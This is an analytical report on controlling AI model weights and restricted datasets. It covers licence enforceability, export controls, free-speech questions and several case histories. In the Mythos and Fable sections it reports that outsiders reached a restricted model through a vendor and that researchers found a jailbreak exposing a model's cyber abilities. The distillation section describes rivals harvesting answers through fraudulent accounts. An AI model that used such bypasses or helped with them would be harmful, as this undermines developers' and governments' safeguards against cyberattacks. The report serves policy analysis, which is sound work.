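Many of these companies train their models on pages taken from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. This better explains their reluctance to sue over their own licences than the cost of a lawsuit, which is unlikely to deter companies of this size. A developer that won such a case would strengthen the website owners' claims, and one that lost might weaken every AI licence.

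Microsoft brought a similar case in December 2024, when it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its hosted OpenAI service, bypass the safeguards and generate harmful images. But Microsoft could sue over intrusion into its own servers, an option Heron's developer does not have.

Public authorities do not have to rely on a licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of real people. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. A statute would apply to Kestrel wherever it got its copy, and voters can change a statute but not a company's terms. Officials would still have to find the offender, usually after the harm has begun.

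California's AI Transparency Act relies partly on private licences. Large AI developers must put hidden labels in the content their systems generate, and their contracts must require licensees to keep the labelling function. A developer that learns a licensee has removed it has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will enforce the contract, but the duty to stop is also in the statute, so it may be stronger than an ordinary licence term.

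### What terms achieve without a lawsuit

Licence terms can influence people who are never taken to court. A company with a legal department may drop a forbidden project even if it would probably win a lawsuit, because winning takes years and costs money. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts that a court would not enforce. If Kestrel were a large manufacturer with cautious lawyers, the weapons clause might have been enough to deter it.

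Terms also give a company that hosts a model a stated reason to close an account. OpenAI cited its usage policies when it banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, and it did not need a court order to do so. Model developers can also ask websites to remove copies. Meta sent copyright notices about unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but stopped as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices.

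The same terms can discourage useful work. The licence for Llama 3.2 forbids users to bypass safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. This may deter a university researcher who wants to test those measures, but not a criminal. Developers also do not enforce some of their own rules. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even though the developers' policies restricted such uses.

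The law protects developers much better when the weights are secret and the developer knows who has them. Trade secret law protects valuable information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A licensee who leaks the secret can be liable, and so can someone who receives it and has reason to know that it leaked. An ordinary contract cannot make that recipient liable. A signed agreement can also set the sum payable for a breach and give the developer a right to inspect. Such an agreement resembles the negotiated contract that Alsup distinguished from X's terms, so it is probably safer from pre-emption.

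| How Kestrel got Heron | Did it accept the terms? | Developer's best legal claim | What the developer can do without a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account on the developer's servers | Yes | Contract | Close the account |
| Secret copy under a signed agreement | Yes | Contract and trade secret law | Inspect, if the agreement allows it |
| Official public download | Yes, by clicking | Contract, if not pre-empted | Refuse access to later versions that it doesn't publish |
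| Copy re-uploaded without terms | No | Probably none | Ask the website to remove the copy |

Fifty licensees with signed agreements therefore have much stronger reasons to comply than fifty thousand people who clicked to accept the terms. But if one of the fifty posts Heron on a public website, the secret is soon lost. The developer might win enough damages to bankrupt that licensee and still not recover the weights.

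### Export licences

A government licence does not depend on a contract or on copyright. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains that American export rules have long covered software and unpublished technical data as well as physical goods. These rules can also apply inside the country, because the government may treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export".

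In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these rules to model weights, as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for many companies based in the United States and allied countries. Heron, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been at just over a third of the limit. The rule excluded published weights and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, it would have covered fewer closed models.

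On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models. His wording is more cautious than the common description of the control as rescinded.

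The exemption for published weights would have had the perverse effect of making careful distributed licensing harder than unrestricted release. American export rules treat information as published if the public can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. If Heron had been large enough for the control to apply, its developer would have needed a permit to send one copy to a vetted laboratory in Brazil under a promise of secrecy, but not to post the file publicly. The exemption was easier to defend when the strongest open-weight models were well below the limit, because releasing them gave away less.

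Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Publication is one of these, because once a model such as Heron is published, someone in Lagos can download it from a server in Singapore without involving anyone in the United States.

Foreign models never pass through an American chokepoint. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. People can download the leading Chinese models and host them anywhere, so Washington cannot switch them off, but it can still penalise American companies whose dealings with a Chinese model break export rules. Beijing does have a chokepoint for models that Chinese companies have not yet published. Thorbecke, in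 *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads China's draft export controls as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now.

Export law is hard to apply to hosted models because the existing rules were written for files and datasets that one party sends to another. After the US government's June 2026 directive to Anthropic, Hoefer asked what crosses a border when a foreigner sends a question to an American server. It could be the weights, the computation or the capability. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business. The effect would be large for a custodian with millions of customers, because it would have to establish each customer's nationality.

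### Weights and free speech

An American law that required a permit to publish weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The amendment restricts only the government, so Heron's developer, for example, may forbid its users to generate hate speech, though Congress often could not. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

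The best precedents for developers come from encryption cases. In the 1990s the US government required an export licence to publish encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued, and in 1999 an appeals panel in California ruled for him two to one. The majority treated the program's source code as speech and the licensing rules as an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

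Nobody writes weights by hand, and hardly anyone reads them for ideas. This weakens the comparison with source code and is the main reason to doubt that copyright protects weights. The free speech and copyright questions could still have different answers. Henderson and Lemley take no position on free speech, but they note that the Constitution may require a different degree of human control than copyright does.

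The government could also argue that it is regulating what the weights do. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. A permit system could rely on this reasoning if it tested models for weapons capability, but not if it rejected them for the political views in their output.

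American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide quickly, bears the burden of proof, and must either approve the film or go to court, which must rule promptly. A permit system for weights could adopt similar limits and publish its criteria. Vagle's advice is prudent even for people who think weights are not speech, because a court might disagree after companies and regulators had relied on the system for years. Unpublished letters would be hard to reconcile with these safeguards. National Law Review reports that nothing about the June directive appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

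### Open source in European law

Regulators in the European Union have to decide which licences count as open source, because the AI Act of 2024 exempts some open-source developers from part of the paperwork it requires for general-purpose models. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use.

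The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not count a licence as open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires very large users to get separate permission, as Llama's does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The guidelines do appear to accept narrow safety restrictions that are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on weapons development has a good chance of passing that test, but a vague ban on "harmful" content is much less likely to pass. The traditional definition of open-source software is stricter and does not let a licence ban any field of use.

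The question hardly matters for Heron, because the exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and Heron's training took more than three times that many. Developers of smaller models have more to gain from a qualifying licence, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. None of this makes a use restriction binding on Kestrel. The Act also excludes AI systems made solely for military purposes, so it would not cover Kestrel's drones even if the company sold them in Europe.

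### How many models carry use restrictions

Auditors can count licences far more easily than they can observe what licensees do. Many licences with use restrictions are Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), whose supporters wanted to share models openly while forbidding harmful uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for any licence with use restrictions. It cites an earlier study, led by McDuff, in which the share of models with these licences rose from close to zero to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. Meta and other major developers drove part of the increase by choosing such terms for popular models.

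For the 2025 paper, the team collected licence information on 1,704,180 models from Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL licences accounted for 12.1% and conventional open-source licences for 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, since only about 38% of all the models had a licence. So nearly 79,000 models, less than 5% of the total, had use restrictions.

McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing. The number of restricted models may well have grown, but 12.1% is a smaller share than the earlier 20%. The share has not necessarily fallen, because the two studies may have counted differently. A count of models is also a poor measure of how many people the terms affect, because it gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as Llama.

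The team also ran a website that generates customised licences and, after removing obvious tests, analysed 308 licences from its first 14 months. A ban on use for "weaponry or warfare" appeared in every one because the website made it and nine other clauses compulsory. Optional clauses are better evidence of what users wanted. The most popular, a ban on intentionally deceiving people, appeared in 25% of the licences. A more specific ban on military and nuclear weapons work appeared in 17%, perhaps because many users thought the compulsory clause already covered it. Licences for research use only were the most common type, although they would not qualify as open source under the European guidelines.

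McDuff and colleagues compared different developers' terms by counting the pairs of neighbouring words their licences shared. Most licences shared at least 10% of these pairs with another licence. The measure can miss agreement in substance, since the licences for Llama and Google's Gemma both forbid harassment but word the ban differently. Kestrel would break a weapons clause however it was worded, but a company that builds on several models has to check whether its product satisfies each licence's wording.

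### Whether the terms survive copying

A model's licence restrictions can be lost when someone builds on it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developer replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Anyone relying on the application's licence would not learn of the original restrictions.

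The figure measures how licence terms are handled, and the resulting harm could be large or negligible. A recipe finder that drops Heron's weapons clause has probably hurt nobody, and an application that keeps the clause may still belong to Kestrel. But the audit does show that the example of the student who re-uploaded Heron without its licence is realistic. It also suggests an inexpensive remedy for developers who lose the terms by accident. The researchers built a prototype that checks almost 200 licence clauses against one another, and they report that it can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications.

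### Whether anyone obeys them

McDuff and colleagues argue that tools for tracking whether people obey these licences are urgently needed. Hugging Face and GitHub have made it much easier to search for licences, but most use of a downloaded model happens on private machines. Known breaches, such as the sexual images made with Stable Diffusion, show that some people ignore the terms, but not how many do, or how many others gave up a harmful plan because of a clause.

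Random checks would probably miss the most dangerous users. Suppose 100,000 organisations run Heron and ten of them use it for weapons. An auditor who inspects 1,000 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096), even if every organisation cooperates and hides nothing. The audit could therefore find full compliance in its sample while all ten weapons projects continued.

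Signed agreements make inspection more practical because a supplier with fifty licensees can visit them all. A custodian that hosts Heron can go further and screen every request.

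## Restricted models that leaked or were shut off

Meta and the French company Mistral each gave a model's weights to selected users, and both models ended up on public websites. Anthropic let chosen partners use Claude Mythos Preview without giving them the weights, but outsiders gained access on the first day. Two months later, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models when a government order led the company to switch them off for everyone.

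### Two licensed models

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights. Meta considered each application separately and gave successful applicants a licence for non-commercial research. On 3 March, seven days later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models through a file-sharing network. The files had evidently come from an approved user, or from someone with an approved user's download link, rather than from a break-in at Meta.

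Meta could do little to withdraw LLaMA's weights after they leaked. It could still reject applicants, but they no longer needed its permission to get the weights. It sent the copyright notices that Henderson and Lemley describe, but users of a file-sharing network keep copies on their own machines, so no single website could remove the file. By 10 March, a programmer had released free software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop.

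In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, asked Meta's chief executive in a letter how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. In July Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its terms, and said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first version. A scheme with that many applicants would have been hard to police even without the leak. Nobody appears to have tied a serious attack to LLaMA, but its largest version had only 65 billion weights and was weak by today's standards. The leak is good evidence of how fast licensed copies can spread, but we can infer little from it about the harm a stronger model would do.

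Mistral had shared its model with a much smaller group, a few early customers. It had built the model by further training Llama 2. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "miqu", and three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of the customers had leaked it. He said Mistral had finished the main training on 27 September 2023, four months before the leak, but he did not say when the customer had received its copy.

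The leaked file was quantised, meaning Mistral had stored each weight with fewer digits to save memory, with some loss of quality. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a supplier trace a copy but does not stop anyone from running it. Mistral knew who its customers were and presumably had contracts with them, so its legal position was much stronger than Meta's. Mensch made no public use of that position, and suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might credit Mistral. Even if he had got the page taken down, copies already downloaded would still have worked.

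### Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose hosted access for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software and written working attacks on some of them. Anthropic therefore kept it from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 further organisations. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported using the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities.

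On the day Mythos Preview was announced, a handful of people who shared an interest in unreleased models began using it without permission through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for a contractor and that information from an earlier breach at another company also helped them get in. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, on 21 April, after the group had shown its reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. The group said it acted out of curiosity, and it had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

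The group was able to use Mythos Preview, but there is no sign that it obtained the weights. Its members could query the model while their access lasted, but they could not retrain it, remove its safeguards or post it on 4chan. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment.

No public account appears to say when or how the access ended. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that the group could still use the model, and Anthropic said only that it was investigating. Anthropic could close the route, and probably did, but it could not take back any answers the group had saved. Its statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorised access", which suggests, but does not prove, that the company learned of the problem from journalists. A custodian can refuse any request, but Anthropic apparently failed for two weeks to notice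 that these requests were unauthorised.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. The earlier leak formula applies to people as well as to copies. If 2,000 authorised users each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so would be 18%. Lindner also said that China must already have got in too. That is a guess, but it is less far-fetched because hobbyists got in so easily.

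### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two more hosted models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. On Friday 12 June the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at about 5.20 p.m. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg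 report, was that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, or face criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic cut off Americans too, which the order did not require, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a good check at login would have left gaps. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' software, which may pass on questions from foreign employees or customers whom the developer never sees.

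Anthropic withdrew both models completely three days after the launch, within five hours of receiving the letter. Meta never managed to withdraw LLaMA completely. Hosted access is attractive in an emergency because it can be shut off quickly, but that speed also meant that one letter could stop the work of people nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

Some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview. The industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received an invitation to join but then learned it would not get access. Anthropic did not explain how it chose who kept the model.

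### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter gave a reason but no evidence for it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the next day that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who described the controls to Politico as "a last resort".

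Unnamed sources gave two further reasons. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one source as saying that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials worried about partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications provider. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls with the company. The other reason was a loss of trust. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes an official complaining of Anthropic's "recklessness", and other sources said that the government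 had told the company its release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI security.

The officials' decision was defensible. They had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model whose unrestricted version could attack important software, and they could not know within a day how much further the method would go. An unnecessary pause would lose customers some weeks of work, but a mistaken decision to wait might let attackers do irreversible damage. Hosted models are also among the few released models whose use a government can stop and later allow again.

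Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that recalling models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry. The company had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

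Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI's open-weight series, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, this use of the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the shutdown removed only what an attacker could get elsewhere.

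But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests cover only what Amazon's researchers found, and a determined attacker might have found more by continuing. Fox Business describes a much worse failure, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. These accounts can't both be right, and outsiders would need Amazon's full report to tell which one is.

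Critics also suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the June order. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it declined to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) reports that one court later blocked a key measure in that dispute on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order. The government lifted the controls quickly, which fits his account better than a campaign to ruin the company, although the threat alone may have been enough to win concessions.

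### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor puts the list at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For those few days the Commerce Department decided who could use the weights that Anthropic held.

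A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on the release of current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

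Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The technical recovery was complete, but some customers had lost confidence. A start-up founder who had relied on Fable said in an article carried by Dawn that losing it had made him see open models as an alternative. The same article reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the shutdown, so the shutdown cannot explain most of the fall. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that politicians from several parties in Europe concluded that a country should not depend on systems another government can switch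 off. One American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's published opinions had previously treated remote access to software as outside export law.

### Government approval of GPT-5.6 customers

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a similar process before its release. Two White House offices asked the company to offer it first to a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed. From 26 June, around 20 companies could use it on OpenAI's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI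 sent the government a list of names and received feedback. Its executives said they could not share how the White House made its choices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

The government's reasons were less dramatic than in Anthropic's case. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards while they were still building a testing framework. OpenAI's own tests put the strongest version, Sol, below the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk. In experiments with two web browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked.

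There was no reported leak, and the general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The drawback was the wait for everyone outside the preview. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it the normal procedure. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports an interview in which Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials.

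OpenAI regarded its cooperation as voluntary, but the government had shut down its main rival's best models two weeks before. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime", and that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, complained of an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Trump's executive order of 2 June had explicitly stated that it did not create a mandatory licence for new models.

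The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this criticism most fully. The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. The article argues that, without public criteria, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other. The example is hypothetical, and the Center is a progressive think tank that regularly opposes this administration. The article also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

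Much of the dispute is therefore about procedure. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the department's record by saying it had quickly resolved the concerns about Anthropic, and Congress could hardly have passed a law in the two weeks that took. That speed meets one of the limits the Supreme Court set for film censors, but a company left off OpenAI's list had no published reasons to challenge in court. There are now fewer written rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective from 19 November formally removed the unenforced 2025 export control on closed models' weights.

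### Distillation

Even if a custodian keeps intruders out, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which doesn't require the original weights. The rival sends the hosted model many questions, saves the answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model to produce similar ones.

In an early demonstration in March 2023, a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. In a small blind comparison, the team preferred the fine-tuned model about as often as the OpenAI model. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley reported that such imitations picked up mostly the stronger model's style and little of its factual knowledge. Training on more and better answers seems to transfer more ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek used 800,000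 answers from its R1 model, most with worked reasoning, to make much smaller models considerably better at mathematics.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 16 billion tokens and cost $480,000 at the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fine-tuning a model of Heron's size on them once would cost about $190,000 at the 2024 price of processors, roughly a thousandth of the cost of Heron's original training.

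A limit on outgoing data does little to stop customers from collecting a model's answers. The ten-gigabyte daily cap would delay the theft of Heron's weights for 80 days, but it would let 16 billion tokens of answers through in less than a week. The custodian has to recognise the customers who are collecting answers, even though they will spread their requests over many accounts.

Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and the company wants stricter controls on the chips its Chinese rivals buy. The number of exchanges shows how much a rival collected but is weak evidence of how much its model improved. The same caution applies to Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable. By 24 July, when K3 was already out, Fable 5 had been on general sale for less than four weeks in total. That was long enough to collect millions of answers,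 but K3's main training had probably begun before that period, so distillation is unlikely to account for most of what K3 can do.

A rival can distil only the answers the custodian lets the model give. If Fable 5 refuses to write attacks on software, its answers contain few examples of them, although the ordinary programming skill a rival copies may still help an attacker. Custodians can also hide the model's reasoning, limit requests and verify customers more strictly, but these measures make the service worse for honest users. Anthropic can close an account when it detects distillation, but the rival keeps the answers and whatever its model has learned.

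### The cases side by side

| Case | Regime | Who had access | What failed | How soon | What the developer could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Licensed download | Approved researchers | Someone passed on the files | Seven days after the announcement | Some web links, but no copies |
| Mistral's model, 2024 | Licensed copies | A few early customers | A customer's employee leaked it | Four months after the main training ended | At most the download page |
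| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hosted access | Eleven launch partners and about 40 others | Outsiders got in through a vendor | The same day | Further use, but not saved answers |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Hosted access | Selected partners (Mythos 5) and the public (Fable 5) | Anthropic could not exclude foreigners alone | Three days after release | All use, within hours |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Hosted preview | About 20 approved companies | No reported leak, but other customers had to wait | General release after 13 days | Further use |
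| Distillation of Claude, by Anthropic's account | Hosted access | Customers, and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Rivals collected answers | Not established | Accounts, but not saved answers |

In these cases, developers that hosted their models could do far more to respond than those that had handed over copies. The table cannot show which regime fails more often, because nobody knows how many similar arrangements existed. Two leaks would be a failure rate of 10% among 20 licensed handovers, but 0.1% among 2,000. Companies also rarely announce that a model hasn't leaked. For example, nobody has reported a leak from the four research institutions that worked with OpenAI on GPT-2 in 2019, but this attracted much less attention than LLaMA's leak after seven days.

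The cases differ in date as well as regime. The licensed models date from 2023 and 2024, when developers had less reason to guard them, and the hosted ones from 2026, when governments and hackers were both watching closely. Some failures never become public, as when a spy agency keeps stolen weights to itself. If the people using Mythos Preview had not shown it to reporters, outsiders might still not know that they had it.

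## Restricted datasets that leaked or were withheld

UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health information on 500,000 volunteers, has tried both distributed licensing and central custody with the same data. From 2012 it let approved researchers download copies under contract. In 2024 it moved most research onto its own platform, and in April 2026 sellers offered some of its records on a Chinese website. The harm is to the volunteers' privacy. Nobody has suggested that the records would help anyone build a weapon, but more dangerous data could leak in the same ways.

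### Approval and contract

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Before sharing their records, it removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers, and gives each person a code. According to a report by a committee of its board (UK Biobank, 2026), an applicant's institution must have a record of genuine health research and must not be in a country under British, American or European Union sanctions. Staff also check each researcher's background, and the project must be health research in the public interest.

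The institution then signs a standard, non-negotiable three-year contract. It may use the data only for the approved project, must not sell it or pass it on, and must delete its copy at the end. UK Biobank may audit the deletion, requires a compliance report every year, and compares published papers with the project it approved.

By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had downloaded records on these terms. The system was far stricter than asking users to tick a box before downloading, and signed agreements with known institutions gave UK Biobank legal advantages. But the institutions wrote their own compliance reports, and UK Biobank had little other way to find out what happened to the copies.

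### A platform with a gap

The platform began as a way to handle genomes, which take up too much space for most researchers to download. It opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. Researchers could never download whole genomes from it, but they could still download most other kinds of data for three more years.

In May 2024 UK Biobank decided to end ordinary downloads. It told researchers in July and finished blocking downloads in August, although some newspapers say "late 2024". About 3,000 projects kept their existing copies until their contracts ended, and some researchers, mainly those working with medical images, obtained exemptions.

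The block covered the files that UK Biobank supplied. Researchers still had to export their own results, such as averages and graphs, because journals require them. Nobody checked whether these files contained records of individual people, so a user could copy a table of participants, alter it and export it as their own work. The rules forbade this, and compulsory training reminded users of them.

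UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had one. By early 2026 it was advertising for suppliers on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, in a notice that mentioned both deliberate and accidental breaches. In March, the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and had chosen to wait for an automated system.

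### Copies on GitHub

Meanwhile, the older, downloaded copies had been appearing in public. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded participants' records along with their code to GitHub, a code-sharing website. UK Biobank confirmed in March 2026 that this had happened dozens of times (Digital Health, *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, 2026).

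The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* summarises the Guardian's earlier investigation of these postings. UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. One file gave hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people. A reporter identified one volunteer's record using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation.

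UK Biobank replies that this volunteer cooperated, and that it knows of no case in which a stranger has identified a participant. That is reassuring about what has happened so far, but a former partner or employer may know the same few facts without the participant's cooperation, and someone who looked up a colleague's psychiatric history would have no reason to tell anyone.

By June 2026, about 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted their data. If all of them still have a copy, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 50%. The 0.1% figure is invented, but it is the same low risk at which fifty holders looked about as safe as a single custodian.

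### The April listings

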